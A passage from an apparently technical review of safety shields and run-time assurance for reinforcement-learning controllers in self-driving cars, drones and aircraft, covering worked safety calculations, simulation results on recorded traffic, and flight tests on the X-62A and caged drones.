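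The aircraft may still fly over the remaining ground. In *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a drone can likewise cross such an area but can't circle there within its distance limits. Before the drone entered, a shield would have to confirm that the drone could either reach a safe circle on the other side or turn back. The route in the Gotthard test had to cross such an area.

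These calculations left out wind, and real aircraft do not follow their planned paths exactly. When Lim and colleagues flew a 5.7-kilogram drone in a steep Swiss valley, it drifted up to 14.6 metres sideways from its path. It stayed within its distance limits because the largest error happened where there was room to spare. That may not always be the case, so a shield needs a margin around the circle.

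An aircraft cannot circle or hover forever, because its battery or fuel will run out. The safety design for city drones in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) therefore has several fallbacks, each for a different kind of failure. The drone hovers if it temporarily loses outside services, returns to base if communication fails permanently, and makes an emergency landing if it can no longer navigate. If it can neither keep flying nor land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

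Hobbs and colleagues report that aviation engineers often prefer a simple climb, descent or turn at a fixed rate to a more complicated fallback, partly because older aircraft have limited computers. Pilots also trust a manoeuvre more readily if it resembles what they learned in training.

### When no action is safe

The safe-set calculation assumes the worst possible behaviour from everything around the vehicle. That worked for a drone with one other drone to avoid, but in dense traffic it can leave a car with no safe action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane with other cars on every side. If they all close in, the car cannot avoid a collision by braking, accelerating or steering.

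The calculation would therefore mark this state as unsafe, along with every state from which other drivers could cause it. Avoiding those states is impractical, because any motorway with more than two lanes can lead to them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car that had to avoid them could never leave the parking lot. According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), if every driver in dense traffic tried to hit the car, it would probably have a collision every few seconds. In such a model, a shield has no safe action to select. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements in that case, if possible.

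Less extreme assumptions can also make driving impractical. If the rule for following distance assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would lose its last term, and the safe gap in the example would grow from 79 to 135 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at that speed would carry about 40% fewer vehicles. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation by an engineering standards body, gives the example of a pedestrian who might jump sideways into the road at any moment. If a shield had to allow for this 5 metres ahead, a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s² could go no faster than about 21 km/h, even if it did not accelerate before braking.

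The problem would remain even if no drivers were hostile. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) examines three causes of crashes: hidden road users, drivers who break traffic rules, and wrong predictions of what others will do. A car that can't communicate with its surroundings can't guarantee worst-case safety against any of them. Radio links between vehicles and roadside equipment would supply some of the information that trains get from signalling. But they would also let attackers send false messages, and their benefit depends on other road users taking part.

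### Assuming that others obey the law

One approach is to limit what the opponent may do. RSS starts from the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable care but not to prepare for everything physically possible. Drivers must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way, and they must take care where visibility is poor. They must also avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

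Hasuo explains that the proofs use these duties both as assumptions about other road users and as obligations that the shielded car must fulfil. No one crashes if everyone fulfils them, but if another road user does not, the shielded car may still be in a crash that it did not cause.

Other methods make a similar change to the worst case. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one that calculates the areas another vehicle could reach, excluding movements for which only the other driver would be to blame. The shield then has fewer dangers to consider and can allow more actions.

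The obvious objection is that people break traffic law. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) models other drivers as following the law often but not always. The duty to avoid avoidable crashes partly answers the objection, because even a car that is in the right can't ignore a reckless driver. But the duty helps only when the car has an escape. If the car is surrounded, a proof that someone else was at fault doesn't physically protect its passengers.

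Someone also has to define reasonable behaviour in numbers. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied its method to driving scenarios and expressed the assumptions as limits on how other road users move. A companion document from IEEE (2024) gives guidance on choosing these values, updating them as a situation develops, and checking the results. Because these values affect safety and traffic flow, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

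### Accepting a stated risk

The other response is to keep the dangerous behaviour in the model but give it a probability, as a probabilistic shield does. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that may be unable to rule out a collision with another drone that flies very erratically, so a low risk may be acceptable.

This approach includes reckless drivers, whom a lawful-behaviour assumption leaves out, but the shield needs an estimate of how often they act recklessly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and suggest a target of one in a billion for self-driving cars. A car that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds makes 18,000 an hour. If the risks add up, each decision can contribute only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ on average for the car to meet that target. Estimating such a small probability directly would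 take an enormous amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that checking even the hourly target by driving would take about 30 billion miles.

The two replies are more alike than they seem. In the following-distance example, RSS assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², the safe gap grows from 79 to 90 metres. Some cars may brake that hard, so choosing 8 m/s² also means accepting a risk, though RSS does not express it as a probability.

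## Which shields have been tried in autonomous driving?

Researchers have tested shielded driving mostly in simulation. The clearest physical test used a model car half a metre long, driving at up to 1.8 km/h. None of the collision rates below comes from a real, full-size car. In the simulations, the shielded cars caused no collisions, but many failed to reach their destination in time.

### A car with only walls to avoid

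In Alshiekh and colleagues' 2017 experiment, a car drove around a block on a 480 by 480 pixel screen. A neural network chose one of eight headings. At each step the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The synthesis program computed the shield in two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed.

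Such a coarse model was enough because the car could turn tightly. It moved 3 pixels for every 7.5 degrees it turned, which gives a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so it could turn away from a wall 60 pixels straight ahead with more than half the distance to spare. Nothing else moved in this simulation. On a road, the shield also has to predict where other road users will go, because their movements determine which space is free.

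### Calculating where other cars could be

Several later shields use SPOT, a program that Koschi and Althoff (2017) developed at the Technical University of Munich. For each other car, SPOT calculates a region that contains every position the car could occupy under stated assumptions, whereas an ordinary prediction gives the car's most likely path. If the shielded car stays outside all these regions, it cannot cause a collision during the period they cover.

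SPOT calculates the region in two ways and keeps the overlap. The first calculation uses only physics. If a car is at position *p* with velocity *v* and can accelerate by at most *a* in any direction, then after *t* seconds it must be inside a circle with

centre *p* + *vt* and radius *at*²/2.

The centre of the circle is where the car would be if it neither accelerated nor steered. For a car travelling at 30 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s², the centre is 30 metres ahead after one second and the radius is 4 metres. After two seconds, the centre is 60 metres ahead and the radius is 16 metres, enough for the circle to cover a whole carriageway.

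The second calculation uses the road layout. It assumes that the other car stays below a top speed, that its engine limits its acceleration at high speed, that it does not reverse, and that it only enters lanes with the same direction of travel. It puts no limit on sideways movement within those lanes, so on a winding road the modelled car can follow the inside edge of every bend and jump instantly from one edge to the other. No real car could do this, but the simplification only makes the region larger. Since both regions contain every position the car can reach, the car must be in the overlap.

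SPOT removes from this overlap any positions that another car could reach only by cutting in too closely ahead of the shielded car. It also enlarges the region to allow for the other car's length and width, and calculates it for whole intervals of time so that it includes everywhere the car could be between two checks.

The assumptions about lanes, reversing and safe distances come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. When a driver visibly breaks one of them, SPOT drops or relaxes it for that driver. For a speeding car it raises the assumed top speed, and after an illegal lane change it adds the lanes for oncoming traffic. The predicted region then grows, which leaves the shielded car less room. But SPOT can only react to a violation that has already begun, so a driver who suddenly swerves into the wrong lane may be outside the region at first.

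Because the regions grow quickly, Koschi and Althoff recommend using them only for the near future. The car plans the whole manoeuvre using an ordinary prediction, and SPOT verifies the first part. The car keeps a verified emergency manoeuvre ready in case the next part fails the check.

The 2017 version covered only vehicles. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) added road users the car cannot see, and *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, also by Koschi and Althoff, accounted for how road users influence each other. But *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) criticises such worst-case methods as overly conservative.

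### From predicted positions to permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) describes a pre-shield for motorways based on these predictions. The controller can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. It receives the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding vehicles within 150 metres.

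Before each choice, the shield plans a trajectory of up to 2.7 seconds for each action and adds full braking at the end. The car never carries out this braking; the shield uses it only to check whether the car would still be in the safe set after the manoeuvre. The shield permits an action if its trajectory avoids every predicted region and passes this check. If no action passes, the shield falls back on an adaptive cruise control that provably keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

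Intersections need an additional check, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) develops one. The shield finds the area where the car's path crosses the possible path of another vehicle and calculates the earliest moment that vehicle could get there. It treats the area as occupied from that moment until the end of the plan.

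Suppose another car is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s. At constant speed it would arrive after 4 seconds, but if the prediction allows for acceleration at 8 m/s² up to 15 m/s, it could arrive after 2.8 seconds. The shielded car must either clear the area within those 2.8 seconds or wait. Its two fallbacks are to brake to a standstill, or to accelerate out of the intersection and then brake. The shield checks both for each of up to 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration.

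A post-shield can make smaller corrections. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) lets the controller choose any steering and acceleration within the car's limits, and replaces an unsafe choice with the closest safe one. The method finds this safe action by writing the car's future position as a formula that depends on the action, so that each obstacle becomes a limit on the action.

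A simple case has only one dimension. A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 17 metres ahead, and the shield looks 0.8 seconds into the future. With an acceleration of *u*, the car covers 16 + 0.32*u* metres in that time, and the model may be wrong by 0.2 metres. The car stays short of the obstacle if

16 + 0.32*u* + 0.2 < 17,

so *u* must be below 2.5 m/s². If the controller asks for 4 m/s², the shield lowers it to just under 2.5.

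This correction would be disastrous, because after 0.8 seconds the car is right in front of the obstacle and travelling at 22 m/s. The calculation is correct, but it covers only the period the shield checks. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic shield guarantees safety only for that period, and they propose adding an emergency planner or requiring every plan to end with the car safely at rest. The motorway shield uses its added braking to keep the car safe after that period. Wang and Althoff combine direct control of the car with a fail-safe trajectory that leads to a state from which the car can remain safe.

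### Collisions prevented and journeys not completed

The two Krasowski teams tested the motorway and intersection shields on recordings of real traffic. For each task, they removed one vehicle from a recording and had the controller drive from that vehicle's first position to its last. The motorway data covers 5.1 hours of driving in Germany, in scenes of about 12 seconds. For the intersection shield, they created about 4,800 tasks from recordings of three junctions in Aachen. Kochdumper and colleagues used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmark problems for self-driving cars.

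The table compares trained controllers with and without a shield. The motorway and junction results come from traffic scenes that the controllers had not seen in training, and include only collisions that the controlled car caused. The motorway controllers used two kinds of neural network: an LSTM, which remembers earlier steps, and an MLP, which does not.

| Test in simulation | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield | Goal reached, no shield | Goal reached, shield |
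|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, LSTM | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Motorway, MLP | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Junction at Bendplatz | 4.1% | 0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| Junction at Frankenburg | 7.2% | 0% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| Junction at Heckstraße | 1.4% | 0% | 75.0% | 28.8% |
| CommonRoad scenarios | 0.5% | 0% | 95.4% | 96.3% |

The absence of collisions is stronger evidence here than it was for Zhao's simulated metro train, because that train responded as its shield's model predicted. The other vehicles on the motorway and at the junctions replayed the recorded movements of human drivers, who could have left the regions SPOT predicted. But the samples are small for a safety claim. Even if the 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios were a random sample of traffic, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15%.

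The recordings also distort the results, because recorded drivers cannot react to the controlled car. They may drive into the back of it, so the two teams left out collisions that the car did not cause. Recorded drivers also never slow down to let the car in, as real drivers might, so the shielded car could reach its goal more often in real traffic than in these tests.

#### Why the junction shield blocks so much

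At the junctions, the shielded car completed fewer than a third of its tasks. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to conservative settings, which the proof requires as long as the shield ignores traffic lights and signs. Such a shield has to assume that a car facing a red light might drive on. The researchers left out a fourth junction because the shielded car mostly stopped there.

They also trained controllers with only one of the two checks. With the lane check alone, the car at Bendplatz reached its goal in 75.8% of tasks, more often than without any shield, and its collision rate fell from 4.1% to 1.9%. With the intersection check alone, it reached its goal in only 43.3% of tasks and still collided in 4.5%. The intersection check therefore causes most of the drop in completed tasks, but the car avoided all collisions only when both checks were active.

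Krasowski and colleagues' conclusion that the lane check improves driving and reduces collisions holds at two of the junctions but not at Heckstraße. There, the check lowered the share of completed tasks from 75.0% to 71.2%, and collisions rose from 1.4% to 2.4%.

The test was also easier than real city driving. The simulation contained no pedestrians or cyclists, nothing blocked the car's view, and the shield was given the exact position and speed of every vehicle. Krasowski and colleagues also discarded tasks that began outside the safe set or in which another vehicle appeared close to the car at the start. These exclusions make sense for testing whether the proof works, but a car on the road would have to handle such situations.

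#### The motorway results

In the table, the shielded motorway car reached its goal less often than the unshielded one, by 7.5 percentage points with the LSTM and 21.7 with the MLP, although Krasowski and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The loss does not seem to come from slow driving in general, because the shielded cars' average speeds were almost identical to the human drivers'. In dense traffic, however, the predicted regions left the car little space.

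Most of the tasks did not require a lane change. The human drivers changed lanes about once in ten scenes, and the trained controllers about once in five. The collision rates therefore come largely from driving in one lane, the part of the task most like driving a train.

The shield's assumptions also affect how close the car may drive to the one ahead. Krasowski and colleagues calculated safe distances with a formula similar to the RSS rule, but assumed a response time of 0.32 seconds and that both cars brake at 11.5 m/s². When both drive at 30 m/s, this gives a safe gap of 9.6 metres, compared with 79 metres for the RSS example values used earlier. The gap would have to be about 27 metres if the car behind could brake at only 8 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, while the car ahead still braked at 11.5. The shielded cars always kept at least the calculated safe distance, which the human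 drivers sometimes failed to do.

#### A shield that cost nothing

In the CommonRoad scenarios, the shield prevented all 10 collisions, and the car reached its goal slightly more often than without it. In one case shown by Kochdumper and colleagues, the unshielded car changed lanes too early and hit a truck, while the shielded car changed lanes later and reached its goal.

One likely reason for the better result is that a small correction to steering or acceleration disturbs the journey less than a ban on a whole manoeuvre. Another is that this shield predicted only 0.8 seconds ahead, compared with up to 2.7 seconds for the motorway shield. The radius of the circle in SPOT's first calculation grows with the square of the time, so it is about 11 times smaller at 0.8 seconds than at 2.7. The shorter horizon leaves the car more room, but it also weakens the safety guarantee. The scenarios also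 differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### What happens when the shield is removed

In the metro experiments, controllers trained with a plain shield seemed to rely on it to hold their speed down. Krasowski and colleagues tested directly for this dependence in motorway controllers by switching the shield off after training. Controllers trained with a shield then collided in 23% of test scenes when they used an LSTM and 27% when they used an MLP, compared with about 1% for controllers trained without one.

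The reason, as Zhao explained, is that a shielded controller never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. If the shield fails, the controller is much worse than one that never had a shield.

Krasowski and colleagues also tried adding the shield only after training. These controllers caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenes, as often as the better of the two controllers trained with it. If training takes place in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, there is a good case for adding the shield afterwards. Training without the shield is also much faster. A training step with the shield took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, because the program had to plan and check every possible action. The shielded controllers needed only a third as many steps, but their training still took 16 times as long.

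A controller can also learn from its shield's corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO, tests two ways of doing this. One adds invented experiences to the training data, and the other changes the error measure used in training. Zoon reports that with either method the controller learned not to propose unsafe actions.

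### A physical car at walking pace

Kochdumper and colleagues also put their shield on an F1tenth, a model racing car 51 centimetres long and 31 wide. The car located obstacles with a laser scanner and did its calculations on board. Its controller was trained without a shield, on four maps that differed slightly from the real course.

To build the safety model, the team recorded the car's movements and set error limits wide enough to include everything they observed. The limits covered errors in the car's response to commands and in its measurements of its own position and speed. The shield then had to find an action that was safe for every error within those limits.

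The car hit an obstacle without the shield, but drove round it and reached its goal when the shield was on. This shows that the whole chain of sensors, model and correction can work on real hardware, which no simulation can show. But the demonstration covers only one course and does not provide a collision rate. The car was also slow, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s (1.8 km/h). It moved at most 7 centimetres in the 0.14 seconds that a correction took to calculate on average, whereas a car on a motorway would move about 4 metres.

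### Shields in realistic driving simulators

The recorded-traffic tests model the car with a few equations. A driving simulator such as CARLA also models the road, the vehicle's response to the throttle and what its sensors detect. CARLA is therefore a harder test, because a shield's predictions can be wrong there.

Zoon tested two post-shields in CARLA, around a controller trained with a double deep Q-network, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The Safety Checking Shield predicts the state that an action would lead to and checks whether that state is safe. The Safe Initial Policy Shield accepts the controller's action only if it is close enough to what a simple driving policy that the engineer already trusts would do, so it doesn't need to predict the next state. How close the action must be depends on how safe the current situation is.

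The car first had to learn to drive straight along an empty lane, and then to avoid other vehicles in a single lane. With either shield, it had no collisions during or after training, and it drove about as efficiently as the unshielded car or more so. The second task resembles train control, since the car only had to regulate its distance to the vehicle ahead. It did not have to handle intersections, lane changes or pedestrians.

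#### Automated valet parking

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis supervised by Bloem at Graz University of Technology, puts a probabilistic shield in a self-parking car. The shield works alongside an emergency braking system. The car park is simulated in Prescan, a commercial simulator, and pedestrians are the main hazard.

The shield calculates the risk of each command using a safety model, a Markov decision process with two parts. The first describes the car and simplifies a detailed digital copy of a real vehicle, the Simrod. The second describes the pedestrians, whose walking speeds follow a normal distribution with different parameters for adults, children and elderly people.

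An example with invented numbers shows how walking speed affects the shield's decision. A car needs 2 seconds to pass a pedestrian who is walking towards its path from 3 metres away. The pedestrian can reach the path before the car has passed only by walking faster than 1.5 m/s. If adults walk at 1.3 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, about 16% of them are that fast. A shield with a threshold of 5% would stop the car. At a distance of 3.6 metres, only 0.6% of adults would be fast enough, and the shield would let the car pass. An absolute shield that allowed for a pedestrian running at 3 m/s would require a distance of 6 metres.

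The benefit is fewer unnecessary stops, but the model takes more work to build. It needs realistic probabilities for people's movements, and it must be small enough for the program to calculate the risks. Cano Córdoba describes this compromise between accuracy and computing effort as the main challenge, and spends much of the chapter building the model and checking the part that represents the car.

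#### Was this the first?

Cano Córdoba calls the thesis "the first implementation of shielding techniques for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators". As worded, the claim is wrong, because Zoon had tested collision avoidance in CARLA in a thesis that appeared four years earlier and had "shield" in its title. Cano Córdoba also used CARLA, in one of two sets of driving experiments, to test shields that allow for delayed observations.

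Cano Córdoba may still have been the first to use shields from formal synthesis in such a simulator, since Zoon's shields use simpler checks. Cano Córdoba's come from the formal methods of Alshiekh, Bloem and others.

Cano Córdoba's thesis provides less evidence about learning controllers than Zoon's. Its shields protected the default driver in the CARLA simulator, which did not learn by RL. This is a fair test of the shields, because a post-shield works with any controller, but it provides no evidence of how a shield affects learning.

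### How a rule-based checker differs from a shield with a proof

Many learning controllers for cars have a safety check that does not guarantee safety under every permitted movement of other road users. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a module that reduces the chance of a catastrophic action, and lets the car abandon a lane change halfway. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a supervisor uses a model of human decisions to predict when other drivers will change lanes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses predictions to restrict what a car may try while it learns to cross intersections with minimal disruption to other traffic.

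Predictions of likely behaviour leave a car more room than SPOT's regions do, and they suit traffic that is hard to describe with exact rules. But Krasowski and colleagues point out that the car can still collide with a driver who doesn't behave as predicted.

Other checks use a distance rule. In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (2018), Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues removed actions that would violate a safe braking distance, and the motorway shield of 2020 grew out of this work. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents safety rules for motorway driving as decision trees, which can be simple enough for a person to read. In the simplest case, with two lanes and all vehicles at fixed speeds, the tree compares the distance to the vehicle in the right-hand lane with a threshold. If the distance is below the threshold, a car in the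 left lane must stay there and a car in the right lane must move left.

An emergency brake that acts at a fixed time before impact prevents collisions only up to a certain speed, which depends on the threshold the engineer chose. Suppose it acts when a car is 1.5 seconds away from a stationary obstacle, and brakes at 8 m/s² without delay. At 20 m/s the car has 30 metres left and needs 25 to stop, but at 30 m/s it has 45 metres left and needs 56, so it crashes. The limit is 24 m/s. A shield based on braking distance would instead calculate the distance needed at each speed.

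None of the experiments above tested a shield in a car in commercial service. A manufacturer's statement that a rule-based program supervises its learned planner doesn't establish that the program is a shield with a proof. For example, the proof for the RSS distance formula requires the car to brake whenever the gap becomes too short. The proof doesn't apply if a program only uses the formula to warn the driver or to give a risky plan a lower score, because the planner can still choose a risky plan.

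## Which shields have been tried on aircraft?

The F-16 fighter has a system much like a shield, except that it overrides a human pilot. Test teams have also flown learned controllers with monitors around them, and engineers have proved a shield correct for a simplified model of the F-16. But none of the flights below combined a proved shield with an RL controller on a full-size aircraft.

| Aircraft | Controller | Monitor | Who could take over |
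|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 in service | Human pilot | Ground-collision avoidance, tested in flight | The pilot is the controller |
| X-62A, dogfights in 2023 | Machine learning | Over 200 limits, tested in flight | Safety pilot aboard |
| X-62A, September 2024 | Human pilot | Filter with a proof for a simplified model | Pilot aboard |
| X-62A or Learjet, planned | RL | Filter based on barrier functions, not yet flown | Safety pilot aboard |
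| NASA drone, 2021 to 2023 | Commercial autopilot, not RL | Set of rules, tested in flight | Remote pilot |
| Drones in a laboratory cage | RL | Filter based on barrier functions | Nobody aboard, but a second filter |

### Overriding a human pilot

A pilot can fly a perfectly sound jet into the ground after fainting in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Crashes into terrain are the leading cause of deaths in the F-16, according to Singletary and colleagues. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent them. It works in three steps:

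1. It predicts the aircraft's path.
2. It compares the path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If the path meets the ground, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classifies Auto GCAS as run-time assurance and treats the pilot as the complex controller that nobody can verify. Auto GCAS uses no machine learning.

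The height needed for the pull-up depends on the forces on the aircraft. Suppose the wings produce lift equal to *N* times the weight, which pilots call pulling *N* g. In Singletary and colleagues' model, an aircraft with level wings and speed *V* changes its pitch angle *θ* at the rate

(*g*/*V*)(*N* − cos *θ*).

In a shallow dive, cos *θ* is close to 1, so the path is nearly a circle of radius *R* = *V*²/(*g*(*N* − 1)). Levelling out from a dive at angle *θ* then costs a height of

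*R*(1 − cos *θ*).

At 200 m/s and 5 g, the radius is 40,000/(9.81 × 4), or about 1,019 metres. An aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive loses 1,019 × (1 − 0.866), or about 137 metres of height. (Solving the equation without the approximation gives 134 metres.) It also loses 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres for every second before the pull-up begins. If it needs two seconds to roll level first, it loses 337 metres in total, 200 of them before the pull-up.

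The monitor therefore has to predict the recovery as well as the current path. If it simulated only the dive, one second ahead, it would step in 100 metres above the ground, too late for a pull-up that needs 137. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this popular approach of simulating only the untrusted controller can fail because of inertia and delays. The remedy is to switch to the fallback while it can still save the aircraft, as the train's braking rule does.

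A single fixed fallback, like the F-16's half-turn, makes the monitor conservative. If a straight pull-up would hit the far side of a valley, the monitor intervenes even when the pilot is about to turn safely along the valley. Miller and colleagues use RL to design a less restrictive switch. At each step, their program chooses between the untrusted controller and the fallback, and it can earn reward for using the untrusted one. They adjust the rewards so that the best policy is safe if its total reward is zero or more. In most of their simulated scenarios, this switch used the untrusted controller significantly more than existing methods did. But RL may not find the best policy, so the learned policy still needs checking.

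Pilots seem to accept being overridden. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, summarise field research in which most pilots trusted Auto GCAS. A comparison of novice and experienced pilots found no appreciable difference in trust, but raised the possibility that novices could become complacent. Such complacency would resemble the dependence that appeared in controllers trained with a shield.

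### The X-62A and its safety trips

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight-control software. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, installed machine-learning controllers in it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, a system dating from the 1990s protected the aircraft. Its "safety trips", as the school calls them, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

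A safety trip is a blunt shield because it ends the experiment instead of correcting a single command. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. But the trips allow the school to let unproven software fly the jet and still rate every flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

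Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The tests ended in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

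This is the best evidence that a full-size jet can safely use a learned controller in demanding flight. But Kohler calls the controllers "machine learning", which includes more than RL. The pilots never used their switch, but that doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted. And 21 flights are too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

### A proved filter on the same jet

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of shield on the X-62A. Their filter, called Guardrails, uses the 180-degree turn described earlier as its fallback, but it mixes the fallback with the pilot's command instead of switching between them:

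command sent = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback command.

The weight *λ* depends on the margin *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe set. Inside the set, *λ* = e<sup>−*βh*</sup>, where *β* is a constant the engineer chooses. With *β* = 1, the fallback supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and all of it at the edge. Since the fallback keeps the aircraft in the safe set, the mixture does too, as long as the aircraft behaves like the model.

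The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights with a human pilot, who tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to roll the jet across a virtual boundary for about 25 seconds, and the filter held it parallel to the boundary. In another, the filter kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to break both altitude limits.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured load sometimes went a fraction of a g outside the range of 0.2 to 4 g that the filter had to maintain. The command was always within the limits, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The jet also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted back and forth between pilot and fallback. Making the fallback stronger would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. In some tests the jet lost speed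 rapidly, because the filter did not control speed and had no limit on pitch angle.

A pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but an RL controller might issue rapid or strange sequences of commands that no pilot would try, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to RL.

### An RL wingman with three layers of protection

The design closest to a shielded RL controller on a full-size jet is a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues examined its hazards in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022). In the test, an RL controller would fly a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft.

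Three layers would protect the wingman. A run-time assurance filter would prevent collisions with the lead aircraft and keep the wingman inside the test area. The safety trips would limit the wingman's flight conditions, such as speed and load, and a safety pilot aboard could take control at any time. The filter is needed as well because a jet can be within those limits while flying straight at another aircraft.

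The filter would use barrier functions. If *h* is the safety margin, the filter permits only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. With *α*(*h*) = 0.1*h*, a margin of 200 metres may shrink by up to 20 metres a second, and a margin of 50 metres by up to 5. The margin can approach zero but never cross it.

Like the train rule, the margin must account for closing speed as well as distance, because a wingman at the minimum permitted distance may be closing too fast to avoid a collision.

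The hazard analysis treats accidents as failures of control, not just broken parts. For each command in the system, it considers four ways the command could cause harm:

- someone or something gives it in the wrong situation
- it is missing when needed
- it comes too early or too late
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

A filter could be unsafe if it returns control to the RL controller while the wingman is still closing in. The analysis turns such cases into safety requirements but does not prove that any particular filter meets them.

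Hobbs and colleagues plan to test the filter with a scripted controller as well as the RL controller. This is sensible because a well-trained controller might rarely come close enough to the lead aircraft to trigger an intervention. The lead aircraft could be a real aircraft, a simulator flown by a person on the ground, or a computer simulation. With a simulated leader, the wingman could fail without hitting another aircraft.

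An earlier project, Have Raider, tested an automatic wingman that used conventional control instead of RL. Its collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

### RL controllers on caged drones

Some RL controllers whose commands passed through a barrier-function filter have determined the paths of real drones. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones inside a cage to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. The RL controller steered a simulated spacecraft, and a drone followed a scaled-down version of its path.

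The filter's rule against collisions works like the train's braking rule. If the gap between the two spacecraft is *d* and the inspecting spacecraft can slow down at rate *a*, its closing speed must not exceed √(2*ad*). With *a* = 0.078 m/s² and a gap of 50 metres, the limit is 2.8 m/s. A second rule, meant to reduce risk in uncertain conditions, allows only 0.32 m/s at that distance. The braking rule is stricter only in about the last 30 centimetres before contact, so the filter leaves a large safety margin.

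Dunlap and colleagues trained 20 controllers without the filter and chose four for the experiments. They made no further changes for the real drones, and they report that the controllers and filter handled real disturbances. A separate filter, based on how the drones fly, kept them from hitting each other or the walls. The demonstration shows that the RL controllers and filter can run together on physical equipment, but the controllers did not have to handle the aerodynamics of an aircraft.

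*Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) tests how a monitor affects safety, mission success and computing time when an RL controller flies a simulated aircraft along a route, in normal conditions and with disturbances.

### A neural network that taxis

Some aircraft shields only have to work on the ground. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network taxis an aircraft. Taxiing is closer to driving than to flying, because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop if something goes wrong.

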